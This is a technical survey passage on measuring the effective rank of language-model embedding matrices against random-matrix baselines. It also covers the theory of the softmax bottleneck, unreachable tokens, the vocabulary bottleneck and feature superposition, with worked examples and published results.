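Some rows belong to no token, or to a token that never occurs in the training text. In the input matrix, such a row gets no gradient and stays at its random starting value unless weight decay shrinks it. In the output matrix, it gets a gradient because the softmax includes its logit at every position. Training pushes all these output rows away from the same hidden states, so they can end up nearly identical.

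Surplus rows usually have a small but nonzero effect on the spectrum. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 271 of them. If they were identical and of average length, they would account for 0.18% of the sum of squares, all in one direction, whereas an average direction accounts for 0.065%. Xu keeps such rows after checking that their mean probability is below 3 in 10 million. Dropping them is equally defensible, as long as this is reported with the result.

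Whether to rescale the rows is a more serious choice. The SVD counts each token once, however often it occurs, but a row twice as long contributes four times as much to the sum of squares. In GPT-2, common tokens have shorter vectors on average, so rare tokens have a greater effect on the spectrum. Scaling every row to length 1 removes this imbalance, and weighting rows by token frequency reverses it. After either change, the singular values are no longer those of the matrix that computes the logits.

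Numerical precision mainly affects the smallest singular values. Llama and Qwen weights come in bfloat16, a format that keeps eight significant binary digits, so each entry can be off by up to 0.4%. These errors behave roughly like random noise, with singular values about 0.15% of the matrix's root-mean-square singular value. Converting the weights to a more precise format can't restore the lost digits, so singular values near that level are weak evidence of what the model learned.

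Computing the singular values can lose further digits. A fast way to find them is to take the square roots of the eigenvalues of the d by d matrix WᵀW. If the smallest singular value is 10,000 times smaller than the largest, its square is 100 million times smaller, which is beyond the resolution of single precision. Xu therefore accumulates WᵀW in double precision.

### What a random matrix looks like

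In 1967, Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out the spectrum of large random matrices. If the entries of a V by d matrix are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, nearly all its singular values lie between two limits:

σ(√V − √d) and σ(√V + √d)

With σ = 1 and GPT-2 small's dimensions, the limits are 224.2 − 27.7 ≈ 196 and 224.2 + 27.7 ≈ 252. The spectrum is nearly flat because each column is a list of 50,257 random numbers, and two such lists are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.004.

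The soft counts follow from the same law:

participation ratio ≈ d / (1 + d/V)

stable rank ≈ d / (1 + √(d/V))²

effective rank ≈ d × exp(−d/(8V)), if d is much smaller than V

| Random matrix | Effective rank | Participation ratio | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,257 × 64 | 64.0 (100% of d) | 63.9 (99.9%) | 59.7 (93%) |
| 50,257 × 768 | 766.5 (99.8%) | 756 (98.5%) | 608 (79%) |
| 50,257 × 4,096 | 4,053 (99%) | 3,787 (92%) | 2,479 (61%) |
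| 768 × 768 | 618 (80%) | 384 (50%) | 192 (25%) |

A high effective rank is therefore not evidence of learning. Developers usually initialise embedding matrices with independent random numbers, so a model begins training with nearly the highest effective rank it could have. If a trained matrix has an effective rank of 80% of its width, it has fallen from 99.8%. The baseline also depends on the matrix's shape. As the last row of the table shows, a square random matrix has an effective rank of 80% of its width, so comparing an embedding matrix directly with a square attention matrix is misleading.

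The random matrix should go through the same preparation as the real one. If γ is close to zero on some coordinates, folding it in gives even a random matrix a few tiny singular values. Unequal row lengths matter much less. Even if the lengths vary so widely that the average of their fourth powers is twice the squared average of their squares, random directions would still give a participation ratio of about 745, compared with 756 for equal variances. A much lower ratio in a trained matrix needs another explanation, such as rows that point in similar directions.

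In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) used the Marchenko-Pastur law to look for learned structure in the matrices inside transformer layers. They studied BERT (an older model that fills in missing words), Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B, and fitted the law using each matrix's own variance. Query matrices, which help each position select the tokens it attends to, had many singular values above the law's upper limit. Attention-output matrices stayed close to the law. In Pythia's feed-forward layers, some singular values were smaller than chance would produce.

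Staats and colleagues tested whether these departures mattered. The singular directions in both tails lined up with the main directions of the matrices' input vectors, while those between the limits mostly did not. They then deleted a tenth of the singular values at a time from all of Pythia's matrices of one type. Deleting the largest tenth damaged predictions most, but in the feed-forward matrices, deleting the smallest tenth did more damage than deleting a tenth from the middle. The published version of *Small Singular Values Matter* reports that after fine-tuning, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential of the ten.

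Their explanation depends on the matrix's shape. A square random matrix already has singular values near zero, so a small one after training is not unusual. In a rectangular random matrix, all the singular values start well above zero, so training can encode information by shrinking one. This reasoning should apply even more to embedding matrices, which are far more elongated, though Staats and colleagues did not test them.

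A departure from the law only suggests that the model has learned something useful. In the GPT-2-sized example, the added 0.5 produces a singular value twelve times the upper limit but has no effect on predictions. Directions that agree with the law can still matter, because later layers can come to depend on random directions. In an appendix, Staats and colleagues trained a small image classifier in a way that kept its weights close to their random starting values. Removing the smallest 20% of its singular values lowered its accuracy considerably, while the same removal hardly affected a normally trained network.

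### Keeping the spectrum and randomising the directions

An independent random matrix differs from a trained one in both its singular values and its directions. For claims about directions, a better baseline keeps the trained matrix's singular values and randomises only the directions. Comparing the two can show whether an effect depends on the model's particular directions or only on its singular values. This baseline can't be used to judge whether the trained matrix's effective rank is high or low, because both matrices have the same effective rank.

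In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) built a baseline with random directions for a cross-lingual test. They wrote the covariance of the unembedding rows as QΛQᵀ, where Λ holds the eigenvalues and the columns of Q are the directions, and replaced Q with a random orthogonal matrix. The real directions did no better than the random ones on this test.

That procedure randomises directions in the hidden space. To test claims about which tokens score highest along a direction, one can instead shuffle the rows of W among the tokens. This keeps every singular value and every hidden direction v, but assigns the scores in each u to random tokens. A reader who finds a theme in the top twenty tokens of a real direction can then check how often the shuffled lists also seem to have one.

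### Comparing models of different widths

Kulkarni and colleagues divide the effective rank by d, which puts models of different widths on one scale and shows whether the spectrum has changed shape. But if a task needs a fixed number of directions, the count is the relevant measure. A drop from 100% to 50% leaves 32 directions at d = 64 and 384 at d = 768. If the task needs 100, the wider model still has enough after the drop, but the narrower one had too few even before it.

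Dividing by d also works better for some measures than for others. With a vocabulary of 50,257, the stable rank of a random matrix falls from 93% of d at width 64 to 61% at width 4,096. A plot of stable rank divided by d against width would therefore slope downwards even for untrained models. The effective rank is barely affected, and dividing each measure by its value for a random matrix of the same shape removes the effect.

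Acharya and colleagues, whose models range in width from 896 to 5,120, order the directions from strongest to weakest and track the cumulative share of total variance instead of the fraction of directions, k/d. This is useful for locating a given vector in the spectrum, but less useful for comparing spectra, because it stretches each one to fit the same axis.

Preparing the matrix and choosing a baseline do not remove the influence of training. Batch size and weight decay also change the effective rank, so Kulkarni and colleagues advise comparing such measures only between models trained under matched settings.

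### What to report

A reader can interpret or reproduce an effective rank if its authors state:

- which matrix they measured, whether it is tied, and its V and d;
- whether they subtracted the mean row;
- whether they folded in the final normalisation, and dropped the direction that LayerNorm removes;
- which rows they left out, rescaled or weighted;
- the formula, including whether it squares the singular values, and any threshold or added constant;
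- the precision of the released weights and of the computation;
- the result both as a count and as a fraction of d;
- the same measure for a random matrix of the same shape, after the same preparation.

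## Theory: what model width allows a model to express

Two theoretical results address whether a low rank limits what a model can do, which measuring its effective rank does not show. The rank of the unembedding matrix restricts which next-token distributions a model can produce, and the rank of the embedding matrix restricts how much a simplified transformer gains from extra width. Both results describe what a model could do with the best possible weights, which training may not find.

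### The softmax bottleneck

In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) treat a language as a list of N contexts, each with a true probability for every token, and assume that no probability is zero. The logarithms of these probabilities form a matrix A with N rows and V columns.

A model of width d computes one hidden state for each of N contexts. Let H be the N by d matrix whose rows are these hidden states, and let W be the unembedding matrix. The logits for all contexts are then HWᵀ, which has rank at most d, however many layers the model has.

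The logits don't have to equal A, because the softmax cancels any constant added to a whole row. They give the true probabilities exactly when

HWᵀ = A + λ1ᵀ

where λ is a list of N constants, one per context, and 1 is a list of V ones. The matrix λ1ᵀ has rank at most 1, so adding it to A changes the rank by at most 1. The right-hand side therefore has rank at least rank(A) − 1, while the left-hand side has rank at most d. If

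d < rank(A) − 1

the two sides can't be equal, and the model gets at least one context wrong whatever its weights are. Yang and colleagues named this limit the softmax bottleneck.

Kanai, Yamanaka and colleagues (2018) derive the same limit in *Sigsoftmax* by taking the logarithm of the softmax. The logarithm undoes the exponential, so the log probabilities in any context are the logits minus a constant. These log probabilities therefore lie in the space spanned by the d columns of W and the list of ones, which has at most d + 1 dimensions. If W has rank r < d, the limit falls to r + 1 dimensions, so a rank-deficient output matrix restricts a model as much as reducing its width to r would.

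### Three tokens and three contexts

Consider a language with three tokens and these next-token probabilities:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Context 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Context 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The log probabilities are −0.22 on the diagonal and −2.30 elsewhere, and A has rank 3. The theorem therefore rules out d = 1. Adding 1.61 to every entry gives 1.386 on the diagonal and −0.693 elsewhere. Each row now sums to zero, so the third column is the negative of the sum of the other two, and the rank falls to 2.

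A model of width 2 can produce these logits with three token vectors equally spaced on a circle: (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). For context 1 the hidden state is (1.386, 0), which gives logits of 1.386, −0.693 and −0.693. Their exponentials are 4, 0.5 and 0.5, so the probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Rotating this hidden state by 120 degrees in either direction gives the hidden states for the other two contexts.

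With d = 1, each token has a single number w and each context a single number h. In context 1, tokens 2 and 3 must have equal logits. Its h can't be zero, since that would make all three tokens equally likely, so w₂ = w₃. By the same reasoning, context 2 requires w₁ = w₃. But then all three tokens have the same number, and every probability is 1/3. The model could instead place the tokens at −1, 0 and 1. With the hidden states that minimize training loss, each outer token would then have a probability of 75% in its own context, and the middle token only 33%.

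The inequality d < rank(A) − 1 is enough to prove failure, but a model can also fail when the inequality doesn't hold. Without context 3, A has rank 2 and the inequality no longer rules out d = 1, but a width of 1 still fails because the contradiction used only the first two contexts. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) restates the bottleneck as an exact condition on rank(A), but this two-context language is a counterexample. Assuming that the layers can produce any hidden state, Yang and colleagues give an exact condition, which is that d must be at least the minimum rank of A + λ1ᵀ over all choices of λ. Subtracting each row's mean from A gives this minimum, which is 2 here with or without context 3. The minimum rank can never exceed V − 1, so a width of V − 1 is enough for any language.

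The theorem also covers only exact matches. Suppose a model of width 2 matches a language perfectly, and then every true log probability changes by a random amount of about 0.001. The new log-probability matrix almost certainly has the highest rank its shape allows, so a model of width 2 can no longer match it exactly. Yet the old model's probabilities are off by only about 0.1%. How much the bottleneck matters in practice therefore depends on how quickly the singular values of the true log-probability matrix fall, which the theorem does not address.

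Yang and colleagues conjecture that this matrix has a high rank for natural language. They note that "north" often precedes "Korea" in news about international politics but rarely in a textbook on American domestic history. They also argue that if the rank were low, every other meaning would be a weighted sum of a few hundred basic ones, and linguists know of no such set. They concede that the conjecture can't be proved without access to the true distribution, so the rank that natural text needs is an empirical question.

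### What a narrow output layer rules out

In *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word* (2023), the example of a restricted distribution uses the words "king", "queen", "man" and "woman". Word vectors often form a parallelogram, in which king + woman = queen + man. The four logits then satisfy the same equation for every hidden state, and exponentiating it gives

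P(king) × P(woman) = P(queen) × P(man)

in every context. Suppose the right answer in some context is "king" or "woman" with 45% each, and "queen" or "man" with 5% each. The left side would be 0.2025 and the right side 0.0025, so the model can't produce this distribution. It can't even make "king" and "woman" both more likely than both of the other words. Chang and McCallum generalised the example in 2022 to other distributions with several separate peaks.

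If a weighted sum of token vectors equals zero and the weights also add up to zero, then the same weighted sum of the tokens' log probabilities is also zero. A vocabulary of V vectors in d dimensions has at least V − d − 1 independent relations like this, which is 49,488 for GPT-2 small. For vectors in general position, each relation involves at least d + 2 tokens, or 770 in GPT-2 small, and is unlikely to rule out any distribution whose absence a reader would notice. A parallelogram involves only four tokens, and it exists because training gave related words related vectors.

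In a trained model, a parallelogram closes only approximately. If king + woman − queen − man is a short vector e rather than zero, the model can produce the 45% and 5% distribution, but it needs h·e = log 81 ≈ 4.4, so the hidden state h must have a length of at least 4.4/‖e‖. Small singular values also require long hidden states, because changing the logits by an amount a along the direction uᵢ takes a component of a/sᵢ along vᵢ. A matrix of full rank but low effective rank can therefore express the same distributions as one with a flat spectrum if the hidden states are long enough. The softmax bottleneck theorem applies to the exact rank, so a model of width 768 with an effective rank of 300 is not necessarily as limited as a model of width 300.

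### How two dimensions can rank any token first

Godey and Artzi prove that a width of 2 is enough to give the most likely token its correct probability in every context, for any vocabulary size V. Their construction places the token vectors at different points on a circle of radius 1. To predict a token, the model uses a hidden state in the same direction as that token's vector. If the hidden state has length α, the token's logit is α, and the logit of a token at an angle θ from it is α·cos θ. As α grows from 0, the chosen token's probability rises continuously from 1/V towards 1, so some value of α gives exactly the right probability. That value and the tokens' positions on the circle then determine the probabilities of all the other tokens.

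This works only if the hidden states can be extremely long. When GPT-2's 50,257 tokens are equally spaced, neighbours are 2π/50,257 ≈ 0.000125 radians apart, and

1 − cos(0.000125) ≈ 7.8 × 10⁻⁹

The chosen token would have a probability of 99.99% if its logit were 10 higher than those of its two neighbours. That gap requires α = 10/(7.8 × 10⁻⁹), or about 1.3 × 10⁹. Near 1.3 billion, consecutive single-precision numbers are 128 apart, so rounding would erase a gap of 10. Longer token vectors would allow shorter hidden states, but the logits would be just as large.

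The same task is easy in 768 dimensions because random unit vectors are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.04. A hidden state of length 20 is enough to give any of the 50,257 tokens a probability of about 99.99%. A model can rank any token first without hundreds of dimensions, but the extra dimensions let it do so with logits of ordinary size.

### Tokens that can never rank first

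The circle construction relies on all token vectors having the same length. In the toy matrix for "hot", "warm", "cool" and "cold", the vector for "warm" is two thirds "hot" plus one third "cold". Its logit is therefore the same weighted average of the logits for "hot" and "cold", so it can't exceed the larger of the two. This means "warm" can never be the single most likely token, and its probability never exceeds 28%. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, would never produce "warm" except in a tie.

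Demeter, Kimmel and Downey described this effect in *Stolen Probability* (2020). A token is unreachable if its vector lies inside the convex hull of the others, the smallest convex region containing them. In small recurrent language models, words their test placed inside the hull had much lower maximum probabilities than randomly chosen words. The effect weakened as width increased.

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, connect unreachable tokens to the softmax bottleneck by counting the orders in which a model can rank its tokens. At width 2, any two tokens have equal logits along one line through the origin. A vocabulary of V tokens has V(V − 1)/2 such lines, which in general cut the plane into V(V − 1) sectors, each corresponding to one ranking. All 6 rankings of three tokens are therefore reachable, but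 only 12 of the 24 rankings of four tokens are. With 50,257 tokens, about 2.5 billion rankings are reachable, out of a total that has more than 214,000 digits. The positions of the token vectors determine which rankings are reachable, and a token is unreachable if it comes first in none of them.

Grivas and colleagues then searched released models for unreachable tokens. For each token, they started with a hidden state equal to the token's own vector. If another token scored higher, they reflected the hidden state across the boundary where the two tokens tie and tried again. If the token still hadn't scored highest after 2,500 steps, they checked it with linear programming, which is slower but exact.

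They found no unreachable tokens in seven language models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2, and the search took fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average. Of 143 translation models, 13 had unreachable tokens. All 13 came from one collection of models of width 512, and nearly all the unreachable tokens were stray characters or rare fragments. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that the same code found none in two more transformer language models.

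Width alone does not explain which models have hard-to-reach tokens. Three translation models that differed only in their random starting weights had 8, 3 and 366 tokens that needed the exact method. Small models of width 256 were easier to check than the models of width 1,024 that had generated their training data. Grivas and colleagues expect a random matrix for 10,000 tokens to have no unreachable tokens once its width exceeds 30. Unreachable tokens are therefore unlikely to be an important drawback of the bottleneck at the widths of current language models.

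### The most likely tokens

Ranking one token first is much easier than matching all V probabilities. In *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) study the cases in between by asking how large m can be if a model must give accurate probabilities to the m most likely tokens.

Fixing the ratios between m probabilities imposes m − 1 linear equations on the hidden state. If the token vectors are in general position, these equations have a solution whenever m − 1 is at most d. It is harder to also keep the other V − m tokens unlikely using only the remaining degrees of freedom. Basri and Jacobs prove that even a random output matrix can do this for fairly large m, and their experiments on random and trained matrices support this result. They also derive upper bounds on m that hold for every output matrix.

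This is a good reason to doubt that the bottleneck seriously limits the text a wide model writes, because the most likely tokens make up most of that text. It is a weaker reason to dismiss an effect on the training loss, which also depends on the probabilities of rare tokens.

### Mixtures of softmaxes and other remedies

Yang and colleagues proposed the mixture of softmaxes to overcome the limit of d + 1 dimensions. The model computes K hidden states for each context, turns each into a distribution with the same matrix W, and takes a weighted average of the K distributions. The logarithm of an average of softmaxes is not a linear function of the logits, so the limit no longer applies. As a control, they trained a "mixture of contexts", which averages the hidden states before a single softmax and is therefore still subject to the limit.

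They tested these output layers on LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words of newspaper text. They report perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. All the models in this comparison are of similar size:

| Output layer | Width d | Rank of log probabilities | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One softmax | 400 | 400 | 58.95 |
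| Mixture of contexts | 280 | 280 | 57.55 |
| 3 softmaxes | 280 | 6,467 | 58.62 |
| 15 softmaxes | 280 | 9,981 | 55.97 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the higher rank, because rank and performance rose together as they increased the number of softmaxes from 3 to 15. But going from one softmax to three raised the rank sixteenfold and lowered the perplexity by only 0.33, and the mixture of contexts, with a rank of only 280, did better than three softmaxes. The measured rank counts every singular value above rounding error, so it doesn't measure how much the extra directions contribute.

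Their character-level experiment is a better test of the explanation. The text contained only letters and spaces, so V was 27, far below the width of 1,024, and the bottleneck could not apply. Mixtures of 7 or 10 softmaxes gave no improvement (1.49 to 1.50 bits per character, compared with 1.49 for one softmax). The rank explanation predicts this result, though mixtures could also help with large vocabularies for some other reason. On a much larger dataset with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, a mixture of 7 softmaxes reduced the perplexity from 42.77 to 37.10. Training with the best settings took roughly two to six times as long as with one softmax, depending on the dataset and hardware.

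Other remedies keep a single hidden state and apply a nonlinear function to the logits. Kanai and colleagues replace exp(z) in the softmax with exp(z)·σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The logarithm of this product is 2z − log(1 + exp(z)), which is not linear in z, so the log probabilities can leave the space of d + 1 dimensions without extra parameters. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities* (Ganea, Gelly and colleagues, 2019) lets the model learn an increasing function to apply to the logits. Gemma 2's tanh step is a fixed function of the same kind. Applying the same increasing function to every logit preserves their order, so it can't make an unreachable token reachable.

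Most language models still use one linear layer and one softmax. Godey and Artzi also show that these remedies do not remove a separate limit on the gradients that pass back through the output layer.

### The vocabulary bottleneck

An input embedding matrix of rank r confines all V token vectors to an r-dimensional subspace. This does not limit the rank of later hidden states, because the layers combine tokens in nonlinear ways. *Which Transformer architecture fits my data?* (Wies, Levine and colleagues, 2021) instead derives a limit on how well a simplified transformer can model dependencies between different parts of its input.

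They measure this ability with the separation rank. Divide the input positions into two equal halves, A and B. The separation rank of a function y is the smallest number R for which

y = g₁(A)·k₁(B) + … + g_R(A)·k_R(B)

where each g depends only on the tokens in A and each k only on those in B. If y is a probability and its separation rank is 1, the two halves are statistically independent. When each half contains one token, the separation rank is just the ordinary rank of a table of y, with a row for each first token and a column for each second token. For example, a function that equals 1 when the two tokens match and 0 otherwise has the identity matrix as its table, so its separation rank is V.

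For a transformer with L layers and width d, Wies and colleagues prove that

log(separation rank) is at most of the order of L × min(r, d)

ignoring logarithmic factors. With an embedding rank of 64, doubling the width from 768 to 1,536 leaves this bound unchanged, whereas doubling the number of layers doubles it. They also prove a lower bound of the order of L × (min(r, d) − number of attention heads), which holds for almost all weights. It requires more than log₃ d layers (about 7 for a width of 2,000), fewer heads than r and, for token inputs, a text length that goes to infinity.

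The upper bound comes from counting the terms of a polynomial. Without a softmax, an attention layer multiplies queries, keys and values, each of which is linear in the layer's input. Its output is therefore a polynomial of degree 3, and L layers give a polynomial of degree 3ᴸ. Each term is a product of variables, so it splits into a factor from A and a factor from B and has a separation rank of 1. The separation rank of the whole function is therefore at most the number of terms. Because the embedding provides only r independent variables per position, a careful count gives a bound of the order of (3ᴸ + r)ʳ, whose logarithm is about r × L × log 3 in a deep network.

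The proof uses a substantially simplified transformer with no softmax in its attention and no feed-forward layers, and the formula for this model also omits normalisation and residual connections. Wies and colleagues defend omitting the feed-forward layers by pointing out that only attention moves information between positions. They also cite a transformer that performs about as well as a standard one with all its attention layers placed before its feed-forward layers.

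However, a feed-forward layer could compensate for a low embedding rank. If 50,000 tokens have different vectors in a subspace of 64 dimensions, a wide enough nonlinear layer can map them to vectors that span all d dimensions. The strict bound therefore does not necessarily hold for a real transformer, although the model would have to use some of its parameters for this conversion. Experiments with complete transformers are needed to determine whether the bottleneck matters in practice.

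### Experiments on embedding rank and vocabulary size

Wies and colleagues trained left-to-right language models with all the usual components for a million steps on 60 GB of English text. They retrained seven of them five times each and found that the test loss varied by only about 0.001.

The first experiment used models with 12 layers and a width of up to 680. Each embedding matrix was a product of two smaller matrices, so its rank could be set anywhere from 16 to 680. The output matrix was separate and had full rank, so the softmax bottleneck could not cause any difference in performance. Reducing the embedding rank damaged performance much more than removing the same number of parameters by narrowing the whole network. With an embedding rank of 16, a model of about 70 million parameters performed no better than a model 25% smaller with a full-rank embedding.

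They use this result to estimate that a full-rank model with about 25% fewer parameters could also match ALBERT, whose developers reduced its embedding rank to save memory. ALBERT's largest version has a width of 4,096 and an embedding rank of 128, or 3.1% of its width, which is close to the 2.4% in the experiment. The estimate assumes that the effect depends on rank as a fraction of width rather than on the rank itself. If a model mainly needs a certain number of input directions, a rank of 128 may hurt ALBERT's performance much less than a rank of 16 hurt the small model's.

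The second experiment compared models of 24 and 48 layers with the same number of parameters, so the deeper models were narrower. With vocabularies of 257, 500 and 2,000 tokens, the deeper models began to outperform the shallower ones at smaller sizes when the vocabulary was smaller. The crossover came roughly where the shallower model's width reached the vocabulary size V. But each token covers less text when the vocabulary is smaller, so a model trained on a fixed number of tokens is trained on less text. To rule out this explanation, Wies and colleagues kept V at 2,000 and limited the embedding rank to 500. The deeper model then overtook the shallower one when the shallower model's width was 504, almost exactly the rank limit. With GPT-2's vocabulary, which is about 25 times as large, the crossover was almost the same as with 2,000 tokens and no rank limit. Increasing the vocabulary beyond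 the model's width therefore seems to have little effect on this trade-off.

They also estimate that T5-11B could perform as well with about 45% fewer parameters, but this concerns a different bottleneck. The model is about 1,000 coordinates wide, but its 128 attention heads have 128 dimensions each, or about 16,000 in total. The bound on the separation rank does not grow with the number of heads, so the extra attention dimensions should add little. Among models of 30 to 70 million parameters, one with the same 16-to-1 ratio performed like an ordinary model with about 55% as many parameters. T5-11B is more than 150 times larger than any of these models, so the 45% estimate is a long extrapolation. Later versions of T5 removed the mismatch by increasing the width.

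### Vocabularies larger and smaller than the width

The two limits apply in opposite situations:

| Model | V | d | Output side | Input side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 50,257 | 768 | at most 769 dimensions of log probabilities | no limit below d if the embedding matrix has full rank |
| ESM-1b (proteins) | 33 | 1,280 | no limit from the width | embedding rank at most 33 |

The softmax bottleneck applies whenever V far exceeds d, as it does in nearly all large language models. The vocabulary bottleneck applies only if developers restrict the rank of the embedding matrix, as in ALBERT, or if training leaves it rank-deficient.

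When the vocabulary size V is below the width d, the output layer can produce any set of logits, as long as its matrix has rank V. The bottleneck is then the input embedding, whose vectors span at most V dimensions. ESM-1b, a protein sequence model with 650 million parameters, has at most 33 independent input vectors in a space of 1,280 dimensions. The same limit applies to byte-level text models wider than 256, because a byte has only 256 possible values. For such models, Wies and colleagues recommend either enlarging the vocabulary by merging frequent sequences of symbols or using more layers and a smaller width. They also acknowledge evidence that byte-level language models can work well.

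For these models, the effective rank of either matrix is at most V. Dividing it by d would limit ESM-1b's score to 2.6%, even if its spectrum were perfectly flat, so the right divisor is the smaller of V and d.

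## Theory: features, word statistics and the shape of the spectrum

A matrix of width d has at most d independent directions, but a model can use them to represent far more than d features, which are properties of its text such as "written in French" or "mentions a dog". Neither the rank of a matrix nor its effective rank therefore measures how many features it represents. According to a separate group of theories, the statistics of which words follow which contexts shape the spectrum.

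### Two features in one dimension

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied a small network that compresses a list x of n feature values into a vector h with only d coordinates, then tries to recover the list:

h = Wᵀx

y = ReLU(Wh + b)

W has one row per feature, b is a list of n learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between y and x. Most features are zero in any given input.

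Suppose two features share a single dimension, with rows 1 and −1 and no offsets. Then h = x₁ − x₂. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 0.8, h is 0.8 and the outputs are 0.8 and 0. If only the second is active, also at 0.8, h is −0.8 and the outputs are 0 and 0.8. The network makes an error only when both are active. Representing two features with a rank-1 W in this way is called superposition.

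Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, use such a pair to show why training favours sharing. If each feature is active with probability p, dropping the second one produces an error of order p, while sharing the dimension produces an error of order p². When active values are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the two errors are 1.33p − p² and 1.33p². Sharing therefore gives the smaller error for any p below 4/7, and at p = 1% the error from dropping the feature is about a hundred times as large.

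The ReLU is essential in this example because every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out. The number of features that fit into d dimensions therefore depends on the decoder and on how many features are active together. If the number of active features has a fixed limit and small errors are acceptable, the required width grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features. Recovering every combination of k active features with one linear map requires a width of nearly k².

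### The Welch bound and the flat spectrum

When there are more vectors than dimensions, some of them must overlap. In 1974, Lloyd Welch published a lower limit on the largest overlap, meaning the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two vectors. For n vectors of length 1 in d dimensions,

largest overlap ≥ √((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

With 50,257 vectors, one for each GPT-2 token, the limit is about 0.036 at width 768 and 0.015 at width 4,096. If the vectors met this limit at width 768, every pair would be within about 2 degrees of perpendicular.

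The limit follows from the singular values. If the rows have length 1, the squared singular values add up to n. The squared dot products of all pairs of rows, including each row with itself, add up to the sum of the fourth powers of the singular values. Removing the n self-pairs and averaging gives

average squared overlap = (n/P − 1) / (n − 1)

where P is the participation ratio. P can't exceed d, and setting P = d gives the square of Welch's limit. The largest squared overlap can't be smaller than the average.

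P equals d only when all d singular values are equal. Vectors that overlap as little as possible on average therefore have a flat spectrum and full effective rank, however many of them there are. For example, three token vectors spaced 120 degrees apart on a circle all overlap by 0.5, which is Welch's limit for three vectors in two dimensions, and their singular values are both √1.5. A matrix with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) represents two features and ignores the third, and its singular values are both 1. The effective rank is 2 in both cases, so it can't distinguish a matrix that represents two features from one that represents three.

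Equal overlaps between all pairs, as in the circle example, are possible only for certain combinations of n and d. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, note that n can be at most d(d + 1)/2. At width 768 this limit is 295,296, which is larger than GPT-2's vocabulary, but such an arrangement may still not exist.

### Weak and strong superposition

Liu and colleagues used the toy model to study how the loss depends on width. Their largest experiments had 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024. Each feature was active independently, and some were active much more often than others. To control the amount of superposition, they changed the weight decay, which normally shrinks weights towards zero. Ordinary weight decay drove the rows of many rare features to zero. A reversed version pushed every row towards length 1, so every feature kept a vector.

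With weak superposition, the network represents roughly the d most frequent features and ignores the rest. Almost all the loss comes from the ignored features, so it depends on how often they occur. If the i-th most frequent feature occurs with frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls as 1/d^(α−1). The loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do.

With strong superposition, the loss comes mainly from overlaps between feature vectors. When only feature j is active, output i receives about wᵢ·wⱼ, so its squared error is about (wᵢ·wⱼ)². The average squared overlap is about 1/d, so doubling the width d should halve the loss. Liu and colleagues tested three differently shaped frequency distributions and found that the loss fell as d^−1.01, d^−1.0 and d^−0.89.

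This rule fails when the frequencies are very unequal. If α is above about 1.5, the rarest features crowd into a small region and dominate the loss, which then falls approximately as 1/d^(2(α−1)). Liu and colleagues inferred this formula from their experiments and a rough geometric argument rather than by solving the model. The toy model also has no transformer layers, and it learns to reproduce its input rather than predict a token.

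### Overlaps and loss in released models

To compare the toy model with real ones, Liu and colleagues treated every token as a feature and its row of the unembedding matrix as its vector. They measured four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), the largest with 72 billion parameters. No row had zero length, and V was far larger than d, so they concluded that the models are in strong superposition. They then scaled the rows to length 1 and found that the average squared overlap was roughly 1/d, but the data were too noisy to fit a line.

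A random matrix would pass both tests, because its rows are nonzero and random unit vectors in d dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/d. The measurements are consistent with superposition, but they don't show that training arranged the token vectors to reduce interference.

For a large vocabulary, the average squared overlap is close to 1/P, where P is the participation ratio of the matrix after row scaling. The result therefore also means that P grows roughly in proportion to the width for these matrices. Liu and colleagues did not subtract the mean row, which can have a large effect on P. If the average cosine similarity is 0.1, the average squared overlap is at least 0.01, and P can't be much above 100 at any width.

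They also measured the loss of each model on four collections of text and fitted the formula

loss = C/d^a + constant

with the same C and a for all models but a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1 but about two margins of error below it. From published results for Chinchilla, a family of models from DeepMind, they inferred a similar exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

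The match is suggestive, but wider models also have more layers and parameters. The number of parameters in these four families grows roughly as d^2.5, so the loss could be falling for other reasons. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the layers contribute to the loss. They expect this contribution to shrink at a similar rate because developers roughly balance depth and width, but they did not test this. Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements support one interpretation of the output matrix but do not identify why the loss falls throughout the network. A direct test would change the overlaps and check whether the loss changes as predicted.

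### A transition from partial to full representation

Guo and colleagues found that width alone can determine whether the toy model represents all its features. They gave 10,000 features the same frequency, with an average of 50 active per input. In narrow networks, the features still split into two groups, one with vectors of similar length and one with vectors close to zero. As the width increased, more features joined the first group until all 10,000 had vectors of nearly equal length.

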